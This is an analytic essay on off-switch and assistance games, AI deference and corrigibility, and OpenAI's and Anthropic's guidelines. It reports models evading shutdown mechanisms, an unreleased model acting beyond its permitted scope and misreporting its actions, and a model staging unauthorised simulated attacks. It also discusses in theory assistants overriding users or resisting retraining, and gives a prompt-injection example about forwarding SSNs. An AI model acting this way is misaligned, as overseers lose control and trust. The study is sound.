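If the assistant always waits for permission, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code straight away and asks only about the newer code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the pair can do, and it requires the assistant to act without asking a rational user half the time.

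Always deferring does worse because a user on version 1.0 would refuse the older code, which works, in case it was the newer code, which would crash her computer. For the assistant, this has the same effect as a fallible user's false alarms.

The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She can then decide correctly in all four cases, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the human knows everything the machine knows, or the machine can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal strategy in which the machine always defers. If instead the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. In ordinary use, the user knows what she wants and the assistant knows what is in the files, so neither knows everything the other does.

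A language model is well placed to explain what it has found, but a coding agent cannot fit everything it has read into a message that a busy person will read. Partial explanations can backfire by making the assistant less willing to defer. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant goes from always deferring to almost never deferring when it is allowed one additional message.

Giving the user more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file game, there are three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user can see only the first digit, the assistant always defers and the expected payoff is 1. When she can see the whole version number, the expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. Her better information makes it worthwhile for the assistant to ask only about the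 code that could crash her computer.

These are constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything similar happens in practice. The user is better off each time the assistant bypasses her, but only as measured by the model's payoff function, and they point out that such functions often fail to capture everything a person cares about. She might value deciding for herself what runs on her computer, for instance. If the payoff function omits that, an assistant that maximises it will bypass her too often, so her higher payoff doesn't mean there is nothing to fix.

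### Inconsistent answers and incomparable options

So far the assistant's beliefs about U have been taken as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a machine that learns them. The human first sends a message made up of her choices between pairs of options, which in the paper's example are risottos with different amounts of butter. The machine estimates her tastes from these choices, considers a new recipe, and then makes it, keeps the old one or lets her decide.

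They model her as boundedly rational, meaning she chooses reasonably within the limits of her attention and judgement. Her choice between two risottos is close to random when they are almost equally good to her, but she nearly always picks the better one when the difference is large. This is more realistic than the 2017 analysis, which represents a mistaken human as someone who wants the opposite of what is good for her. That representation is harmless for a single yes-or-no decision, however.

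The results agree with the original theorem. A machine that is uncertain about a human's tastes should always defer to her if she is rational. If she is only boundedly rational, an uncertain machine may or may not be right to defer, but a machine with no uncertainty never should. This was tested in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from. Machines using the three learning methods that kept track of uncertainty sometimes deferred, while machines using the fourth, which kept only the single most likely estimate of her tastes, never did.

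Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not build AI systems on models that fail to account for uncertainty, including standard neural networks that output a single estimate. Their result supports this for machines that decide whether to defer by calculating expected value. It doesn't show that deference can only come from uncertainty, because a machine could also be following a rule to defer.

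The case is harder when the human cannot rank the options. She might be choosing between a job that pays more and one that leaves more time for her family, with no way to weigh money against time. Benavoli and colleagues represent this by giving her several utility functions at once. One option then counts as better than another only if it dominates the other by their chosen standard, for example by being at least as good on every function and better on at least one. An uncertain machine can still do no better than defer to a rational human, but if she is boundedly rational, whether deferring is best depends on the details of the case.

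Incomparable options also make a person look less reliable than she is. Someone forced to pick between two options she cannot rank may choose differently the next time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up by the same three authors, proves that a machine which assumes she can always rank her options will interpret these reversals as a sign of bounded rationality. By the earlier result, it then has less reason to defer to her. Developers of language models often collect such forced choices when they ask raters which of two answers is better. Letting raters say "neither" would avoid some of the confusion, as would a user model that treats reversals as a sign of hard choices instead of poor judgement.

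### When waiting has a price

The theorem assumes that asking doesn't lower the payoff. If asking lowers it by c, the assistant should defer only when Δ is greater than c. In the email example, asking a perfectly rational user is worthwhile if c is below 4. If she errs 10% of the time, the limit falls to 2.8. For the assistant that was 99% sure, the limit is 0.2 even if she never errs. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a machine with no uncertainty will never defer, even to a rational human, once sending messages lowers its payoff. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the machine for sending messages. That would remove any artificial penalty, but the user would still have to read the messages.

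Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and a corrigible machine lets people correct it or turn it off.) The robot would hardly ever do anything its owner objected to, but she would find it useless. A robot that asks only when it has serious doubts is more useful, but each time it acts without asking, it fails to defer under the off-switch game's definition.

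This result arises partly because the game defines "acting" as acting in a way that leaves the human no chance to intervene. A coding agent that runs a test without asking usually leaves its off switch alone, so the user can still interrupt it. Freedman and Gleave make a similar point about their robot, which skips some questions but still shuts off when told to. Each question takes the user's time, whereas a working off switch takes none until she uses it. The time questions take is therefore a good reason not to ask permission constantly, but a poor reason to disable the switch. It matters most for actions she could neither interrupt nor undo, like permanent deletion, because asking first is then her only protection.

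Waiting can also be a disadvantage because of what others do in the meantime. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether systems that would defer when acting alone still defer when they interact. If two agents are bidding for the same thing on behalf of different people, the one that pauses for approval may lose it to the one that doesn't. Each therefore has a reason to act first, even if both are unsure what their users want.

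### Stopped by a user, corrected by a user, retrained by a developer

In the theorem, one human knows U, holds the switch and receives the payoff. For a language-model assistant, these roles can belong to different people, and an intervention can do several things other than end the game with a payoff of zero.

The case that best fits the theorem is a user who stops an assistant in the middle of her own task, because she knows what she wanted and will live with the result. The theorem matters little in an ordinary chat window, where the stop button cuts the model off from outside and the model can't disable it. It matters more for a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a language model works through several tasks and learns partway that it will be shut down when it starts the next one. Some models,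 including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that are meant to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

Nobody had designed these models as players in an assistance game, so their behaviour doesn't count against the theorem. It does show that resistance to being stopped is a practical problem for current kinds of agent. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of progress on the task could justify evading it. This is closer to a rule than to deference arising from uncertainty.

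Stopping an agent halfway is also seldom worth exactly zero. Suppose an agent has renamed a column in a database and updated half of the programs that use it. If the user stops it now, some of her software will no longer run. A rational user who knew this would weigh it, so the agent could safely leave the decision to her. If she doesn't know, this resembles the file game, and the agent may calculate that it should finish before it lets her intervene. The agent would do better to explain the problem and offer to restore the old name. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for cases like this by defining the desired behaviour relative to particular circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may vary. It also drops the usual requirement that a machine must never try to bring about its own shutdown, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps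 ought to encourage people to stop it.

When the user corrects an assistant, she wants it to carry on differently. The original game has no move for this, and adding more rounds without one can lead the robot to stay on when told to shut off. In an example from Freedman and Gleave, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but it treats the command as a rejection of that action only. Because the other action might be valuable in the remaining 99 rounds, the robot stays on and proposes that one next.

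They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she says "shut off" when she could have said "wait", the robot can conclude that no other action is worth staying on for. Users of chat assistants can already give such replies, and much more informative ones. For example, "Keep the receipts" rejects one plan and supplies most of a better one. But the assistant still has to tell a correction from an order to stop, and one that reads every "stop" as "try something else" would behave like the robot before "wait" was added.

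Corrections also differ in whether they concern what the user wants or how to achieve it. When the user says she wants the receipts kept, she is the authority, and the theorem gives the assistant a strong reason to listen. When she tells a coding agent to skip a failing test because the test must be wrong, she is making a claim about the code, and the agent may have better evidence. By the calculation above, it should then override her if it expects her to be mistaken often enough. Uncertainty about θ therefore supports deferring to users about their goals much more strongly than about how to achieve them, although many corrections to coding agents are of the second kind.

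Retraining is the furthest from the original game. The developer decides on it, and usually has never met the user and does not know her θ. An assistant that serves the user's interests has reason to accept retraining only if it expects the developer's decision to reflect those interests, for example because the developer has seen thousands of complaints that no single conversation would reveal. If it suspects that the developer wants to sell more subscriptions at users' expense, it could resist the developer for the same reason it deferred to the user. The original game gives shutdown a payoff of zero because a machine that has been switched off does nothing more. A retrained machine goes on acting, perhaps towards a different goal, so the assistant would have to compare its own future service with that of its successor.

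Developers also retrain a system largely because its goal may have come out wrong, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* describes a machine that already has the right goal, to serve the human, and lacks only information about what that involves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving a machine that goal a difficult open problem, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept updates. Carey made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors and should accept redirection even if it does. If training on ratings has produced an assistant that seeks approval, the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* gives no reason to expect it to accept the retraining that would correct this.

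## The case for following instructions, with deference set by rule

If training has left an assistant confidently pursuing the wrong goal, the off-switch argument gives it no reason to accept correction. In their published guidelines, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead ask their models to let people stop and correct them whether or not the models have any doubts.

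OpenAI also builds the rest of its design around instructions. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant works out which instructions apply, ranks them by who gave them, and carries them out within fixed limits. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the ranking essentially unchanged. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness, but on oversight they ask for something close to a rule.

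### Whose decision it is

Suppose a user tells her assistant to book the 6 a.m. flight to Lisbon. The assistant knows from past messages that she sleeps badly and has twice regretted an early start. Even after taking her request into account, it estimates a 70% chance that the 10 a.m. flight would suit her 20 points better and a 30% chance that it would suit her 10 points worse. The last seats are selling and she is not answering messages. In an assistance game, her request is evidence about θ, and switching to the later flight has an expected gain of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11, so the assistant books the later flight.

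Supporters of instruction-following would object that she was making a decision about her own trip, not offering evidence. That decision settles what the assistant should do, even if the assistant's estimate is accurate. The assistant can remind her of the earlier regrets if it gets the chance. But a secretary who quietly changed the booking would have overstepped, even if the boss later admitted that the 10 a.m. flight was nicer.

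OpenAI takes this side in the 2026 edition. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help her think it over, but it should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. In an assistance game, by contrast, a sufficiently reliable prediction would be enough reason to act.

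A defender of assistance games can answer that people mind being overruled, so the reward function should include a penalty for it. With a penalty of 15, the expected gain of 11 from overriding her is too small, and the assistant books the 6 a.m. flight after all. But if the later flight might suit her better by 40 points, the expected gain rises to 25 and the assistant overrides her again. To prevent this in every case, the designer has to make the penalty larger than any possible gain, and then the assistant obeys because of the penalty, however uncertain it is about what she wants. The dispute is therefore about whether her right to decide is one more quantity to weigh or a limit on the weighing. For a choice like the flight, which mostly affects her, treating it as a limit seems more natural.

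The same reasoning covers limits on what the assistant may do. When a user asks for a business trip to London, OpenAI's model answer in the 2025 edition proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for finishing the bookings. Once she agrees, OpenAI says the assistant has to stay within those terms, even when going beyond them looks better for her. If the only sensible itinerary costs $4,050, the assistant has to ask her first, however sure it is that she would pay. The 2026 edition still has the rule, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report on the update.

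Respect for the user's authority also handles some cases that uncertainty about θ handles badly, such as when a user tells a better-informed coding agent to skip a failing test. If the code is hers, an agent that respects her authority tells her why it thinks the test is right and then skips it. This argument applies only to what is hers, so her instruction doesn't settle what should happen to a colleague's files or a customer's money.

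### What an outsider can check

In one example from the 2026 edition, as Clubic describes it, a model is allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If it paid $6,000 under that permission alone, anyone with access to the payment log could see that it had broken the limit.

Suppose the company had instead told the assistant to pay whatever it was confident the company would approve. An auditor checking whether the $6,000 payment was proper would have to reconstruct the assistant's prior, its user model and everything it had read, then find out what the company wanted. Even if the company hadn't wanted the payment, that would be weak evidence that the assistant acted improperly, because a well-founded belief held with 95% confidence is still wrong one time in twenty.

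In the 2025 edition, OpenAI proposes storing the agreed terms of a task in a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Each record also needs a timer. When it expires, the assistant stops until the user confirms new terms. A simple program can compare a purchase with the maximum cost without any information about the user's preferences, and it could enforce the limit as well as audit it.

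OpenAI applies a similar test to its written rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly following or breaking the rules. It also argues that, however clever the model is, explicit, general policies give more consistent results than a fresh judgement each time, because an assistant can see only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

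This sometimes means ignoring an inference that is probably correct. If a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, the assistant may have good reason to think she would prefer a partisan answer. Clubic reports that under the 2026 edition, it should still give her the arguments on both sides unless she explicitly asks for a partisan view. OpenAI's reason is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. A user can see and withdraw her own instructions, but she may not know that the assistant has inferred something about her.

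Evaluators and developers can check inferred preferences to some extent. Evaluators can test whether an assistant is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure, and developers can read the system's hypotheses if it keeps an explicit list. These checks show how reliable the system is on average, but a user can't use them to work out what it might do with her bank account tonight. If she sets a spending limit, she knows the most it can spend.

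Rules also suit some decisions better than others. Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules make violations easier to spot and models harder to manipulate, but say that rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that training Claude on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, might lead it to see itself as caring more about avoiding blame than about the person. They would keep rules mainly for cases where errors are severe, judgement is unreliable or a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Payments and permanent deletions fit that description much better than the tone of a letter does.

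### When several people have a say

A standard assistance game has one user and one θ. A commercial assistant usually works for at least two parties, because a company that licenses the model to build a product also has preferences. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI ranks the possible sources of instructions as follows.

| Level | Source | What prevails over it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself | Nothing |
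| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | Root rules |
| Developer | The company building on the model, or OpenAI's defaults | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the product, or OpenAI's defaults | All of the above |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults on matters such as style | All of the above, and hints from context |
| No authority | Web pages, quoted text, the output of tools | These cannot instruct the model unless someone with authority says so |

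In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up the model as a mathematics tutor and tells it to give hints but never the full solution. A student of about fourteen tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model keeps giving hints, because developers' instructions take priority over users'.

The two-player game leaves open whose θ the tutor should serve. A designer could add the two reward functions, but the result depends on how she scales them. Suppose hints are worth 0 to both the student and the developer, and the full solution is worth +10 to the student and −4 to the developer. The sum is +6, so the tutor gives the solution. If the designer triples every number in the developer's reward function, the developer's choices stay the same, because tripling changes neither the order of the options nor the gambles it would accept. But the sum becomes 10 − 12 = −2, and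 the tutor gives hints. The tutor can't learn which scale is right from their choices alone, however long it watches them.

This shows that more evidence about preferences can't replace a decision about how much each party's preferences count. OpenAI makes that decision in a document that the developer and the student can both read. The point doesn't refute assistance games with more than two players, which Hadfield-Menell has said a realistic version would need.

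OpenAI also puts itself at the top of the ranking. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a fair reason to let developers and users decide most things. But OpenAI still writes the root rules, and the ranking alone is no reason for anyone outside the company to accept them.

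A ranking of instructions also doesn't protect people who aren't giving any. In another of the 2026 examples, a user wants a birthday invitation for his friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. Clubic reports that the model should suggest something like ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety. Leo has no place in the ranking, so OpenAI needs a separate norm about confidences. Askell and Carlsmith explicitly separate the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider.

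Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a deeper justification for such norms in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences poorly represent what people value, partly because people hold values they cannot reduce to a single scale. They would therefore align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. Everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate those standards.

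On this view, the tutor should withhold the solution because of what tutors are for, and the developer's instruction is legitimate because it fits that role. This explains the example better than a ranking alone, and it would also explain why a developer's instruction to insult weak students should carry less weight. But the argument only partly supports existing guidelines. OpenAI collects public comments on its document and has revised it in response, which falls short of negotiating with everyone affected. A good tutor also has to work out what a student has misunderstood, so role-based norms leave plenty of room for uncertainty about the person being helped.

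### Deference that does not depend on doubt

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI allows its models only the goals that their instructions entail. It expressly forbids them to adopt goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials. The 2026 edition adds a section on the subject which, according to Mowshowitz, requires models to actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, to keep their actions legible, and to flag any evidence that they are misaligned.

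Askell and Carlsmith ask for less. They say Claude should not actively undermine properly authorised people who act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop, and they want this to hold "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They don't require Claude to obey every user, or even Anthropic.

An assistant in the off-switch game, by contrast, defers less as it grows more confident. The assistant that was 99% sure that a deletion was worth +10 and not −20, for example, would bypass a user who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. If its training was flawed, and assistants this confident are right only 90% of the time, acting alone is really worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and deferring is worth about 8.5. The assistant makes the wrong choice, and nothing in its own calculation reveals the mistake. A rule to defer would have given the better result because it doesn't depend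 on the assistant's confidence.

This argument still involves doubt, but it is the developer's doubt about the model. Askell and Carlsmith justify their request by arguing that training is far from perfect, so any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. They want people to be able to find and correct these before they spread. The rule leads to a worse outcome whenever the model is right and the person stopping it is wrong, and they accept this for the current period of AI development. But the rule protects "appropriate" oversight, so a model still needs some judgement to tell an authorised overseer from someone who has stolen a password.

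Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), a series of online essays, he proposes training a system to pursue only one goal, keeping its human principal able to understand and correct it. He argues that if the system cares about anything else for its own sake, it has a reason to resist corrections that threaten that thing. He also hopes that small errors would be survivable, because even a roughly corrigible system would help its developers find the remaining faults.

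Anthropic has chosen the kind of mixture that Harms warns against. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to have good values of its own but to put oversight first when the two conflict. They think a mix of judgement and a few well-explained rules tends to generalise better than unexplained constraints. Harms expects the values to work against the rule, while Askell and Carlsmith expect them to help the model understand the rule's purpose. This disagreement is about what trained models learn, and only experiments are likely to resolve it.

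Seth Herd makes a more practical case in *Instruction-Following AGI Is Easier and More Likely than Value Aligned AGI* (2024). He expects developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) to aim for a system that follows instructions, because this resembles what they already build and because they would not have to get human values right at the first attempt. They could ask the system what it planned to do, correct its misunderstandings and tell it to stop. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". The system has to understand the latest instruction well, but it doesn't need a complete account of what people care about before anyone can safely switch it on. Herd has also written about the danger that a powerful system of this kind serves whoever gives the instructions, including people who want to harm others.

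### Instructions still need interpreting

An assistant has to work out what someone means before it can do it, which brings back much of the uncertainty that the design seemed to avoid. In the 2025 edition of its text, for example, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to let what they say and the context override that assumption. In the terms of an assistance game, this is a prior and an instruction to update it, though OpenAI gives no numbers.

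The 2026 edition calls for more inference. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. For instance, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may rely on the user's earlier remark that she wants predictable hours, provided that it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it.

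In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked the model to stop her ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if she confirms, but it should order cupcakes for her child's class without asking. Read literally, her instruction might cover both orders, so the model can tell them apart only by guessing why she gave it.

Literal compliance can also do harm. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI imagines a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. An assistant that weighed several readings of the request would probably have avoided this, so the example favours uncertainty. The 2026 edition includes a case that does not favour it, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline explains that it makes exceptions only for bereaved customers. The model must not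 invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether she is willing to pay. A better estimate of her preferences would not rule out the lie, because she may care more about the $150 than about lying to an airline. The model needs a rule about honesty, or some concern for people other than the user.

These replies weaken the argument from predictability. Anyone can check whether an assistant spent more than $4,000, but two careful readers may disagree about whether it respected the spirit of a request. More examples in the guidelines would help if they covered difficult cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases.

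The replies weaken the argument from authority much less. An instruction-following assistant can estimate what its user wants and still be limited in how it uses the estimate. It may use the estimate to interpret her words, fill in details she left out or warn her that she is about to make a mistake, but not to overrule a clear instruction about her own affairs. An assistant in a basic assistance game has no such limit, so the designs differ even if both assistants keep track of the same possibilities.

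### Getting a model to keep the rule

Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its own guidelines. Training can lag behind a revision of the guidelines or accidentally teach the opposite of what the company intended, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This last possibility is a particular problem for deference by rule, because a model that has learned to stop when asked only in familiar settings looks the same in those settings as one that has learned the general rule.

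GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of the difficulty. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The rule about agreed limits is meant to prevent failures much like these.

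The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training for persistence may therefore have made the model less likely to stay within its limits, but this is a guess, since OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause. The press reports give no failure rates, so it is hard to say how serious the problem was.

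OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model carried out an unauthorised attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some tests the model continued even after the institute explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

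The model's written reasoning is more informative than the percentages. It sometimes concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those runs it had understood the limit, so understanding the instruction better would not have helped, though more doubt about whether the action was harmless might have. But under the off-switch calculation, an assistant confident that the action was harmless would also have gone ahead. A rule that binds regardless of confidence is meant for such cases, and the rule here was sound, but the model had not reliably learned to follow it.

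These failures are evidence that deference by rule is not easy to achieve, but they support the argument from predictability. The institute could identify the violations because it had stated the permitted scope in advance, and OpenAI could hold GPT-6.1 Astra back because it had a standard that the model failed to meet. When OpenAI published the new edition a month later, it acknowledged that its models still did not fully reflect the document and said it was exploring new training methods, as Infobae reports.

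## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about asking

A model that has learned to stay within its limits still has to decide repeatedly during a task whether to ask its user something or carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written guidance on this, and parts of it look like what a model in an assistance game would do. If the resemblance is close enough, a model that follows the guidance may behave almost the same as one designed around an assistance game.

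The October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes an example nearly the same as the inbox request. A user wants to unsubscribe from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. In the answer OpenAI approves of, the assistant warns her that mistakes could be hard to undo. It offers to show her a list of unopened newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, then asks whether that sounds good. In the answer OpenAI rejects, the assistant starts unsubscribing and deleting at once.

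### From "when necessary" to "when appropriate"

OpenAI's advice on asking questions has changed since the first edition of its Model Spec. The 2024 default was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" (Mowshowitz, 2024, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). By February 2025, it had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Taken literally, "necessary" limits questions to cases where the model can't sensibly go on without an answer, while "appropriate" also allows questions that would merely help. The addition of "State assumptions" matters more, because instead of asking, the model can proceed on an assumption, tell the user what it assumed and let her object.

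OpenAI made its advice on asking a guideline, the weakest level in its ranking, which context alone can override. So if a user always answers questions with "just pick one", the model should ask her less often, even if she never told it to.

In the same February edition, OpenAI (2025) better explains when a question is useful, writing that the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals". This is the central idea in calculating the value of information. If the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user answered, the question can't improve the outcome, however uncertain the assistant is.

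The next large change came in September 2025, when OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare such an agent to a consultant who works under a written agreement with a client. The updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mostly covered other matters, such as teenage users and false premises in questions. In the edition of 29 October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI expanded its discussion of unclear requests. The model should cover several readings in one answer if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. It should also check when the user might not endorse her own request on reflection, which is a reason to ask even when the request is clear.

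### Guess sensibly and show the guess

OpenAI has its models assume by default that users want what an average, reasonable person would want. One reason, given in the October 2025 edition, is "avoiding unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". A user who pastes an error message without a request probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes only code and its failed tests probably wants a fix. The assistant should supply these without asking.

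When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI tells the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. A robust answer works under several readings. OpenAI's example is the question "Is the tooth fairy real?", which might come from an adult testing the model or from a parent with a child looking on. In the approved answer, the assistant says that some people believe in her and some don't, and that what matters is the feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. This is slightly evasive for an adult but harmless if a child is reading.

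A safe guess commits to one reading of the request but is easy for the user to correct. For the business trip to London, the assistant tells the user it will assume she prefers non-stop flights. She can reply "one stop is fine", and if she says nothing, the assistant has probably guessed right.

Memory makes some questions unnecessary. Clubic describes an example from the 2026 edition in which a user asks for a marketing plan covering the next three to five years. The model should use the names of the three restaurants she mentioned in earlier conversations, not ask which business she means. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed advice on style from that edition. According to Infobae, it reasons that style should suit each person, and that a person's feedback and context are the evidence of their preferences. This is close to replacing a prior over all users' preferences with a posterior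 for one user.

OpenAI asks for more care when the user's message may not reflect what she wants. She may have left out a "not" or pasted in text she hasn't read. In one example, she asks for help summarizing an article on productivity, and the pasted text ends with an instruction to search her email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The approved answer drafts the summary without asking first, then points out the odd instruction, which could hurt her, and asks whether she meant it.

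### Settling the terms before work begins

An agent booking a trip or reorganising a database faces many small uncertainties, and its mistakes may be permanent. When the user's wishes are unclear, OpenAI tells agents to err on the side of caution and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. They should prefer actions that can be reversed, ideally by the assistant rather than the user. Before an irreversible step, they might make a backup or try a dry run.

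Asking about every step would interrupt the user too often, so OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree on a scope that sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI says a good scope resolves the most important uncertainties about the user's goals and leaves few reasons to interrupt later. In the London trip example, the assistant proposes flights, hotel, local transport, budget, payment account and deadline in one message, which the user can approve with one word. In another example, the user has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks for a memory leak to be fixed, so the assistant fixes it without asking for approval.

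OpenAI also warns that a scope can be too narrow, because a user who is asked to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything.

The off-switch calculation shows how much damage trivial questions could do. On the original figures, deleting the emails at once is worth 4 and leaving the decision to a rational user is worth 8. Suppose the user reads a request for confirmation with probability *a* and then decides correctly, but otherwise clicks "yes". Asking is then worth 4 + 4*a*, minus a penalty for asking. If that penalty is 0.5 and she reads nine requests in ten, asking beats acting by 3.1. If a stream of trivial requests has worn her down to reading one in ten, asking is worse than acting by 0.1. Each trivial question may have seemed almost harmless, but together they made the important one not worth asking. An assistant that assesses each question separately will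 miss this effect, but one that plans over many rounds can account for it, provided that its user model allows for her attention to decline.

OpenAI has also changed its products to make corrections easier. According to its release notes, since March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan before it answers, so the user can redirect it while it works. This gives users much of the benefit of being asked a question without having to answer one.

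### Anthropic's advice

Askell and Carlsmith give Claude similar but simpler advice. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what someone wants, reading the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

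Anthropic also distinguishes the immediate request from the aims and unstated standards behind it. A user who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. She probably also expects the code to stay in the same programming language. Claude should not speculate much further about what she "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

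Askell and Carlsmith treat excessive caution as a failure with real downsides. They say Claude shouldn't refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms or bury an answer in needless caveats. They point out that waiting for a human during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time, and suggest that Claude find a way to put its question to someone and keep working in the meantime, or make a choice that is clear and reversible. They make an exception for potentially destructive actions, because the moment just before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

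This is much like the plan for the client's rough notes, where the best assistant checked the figures first because any format would need them. Both companies describe the considerations such a plan has to balance, but neither gives its models a formula.

### Would an assistance game recommend the same thing?

One could argue that the dispute is mostly about words. Suppose the assistant in an assistance game has a good prior about what the user wants, so that it usually guesses right, and the game penalizes questions heavily but corrections only lightly. The assistant will then guess, show its assumptions, and ask only before doing something expensive or permanent, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic recommend.

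The inbox shows how far this works. Suppose archiving the promotions is worth 9 if the user wanted them gone, because they still take up some space, and −1 if she needed some of them, because she has to go and find them. With the off-switch example's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2:

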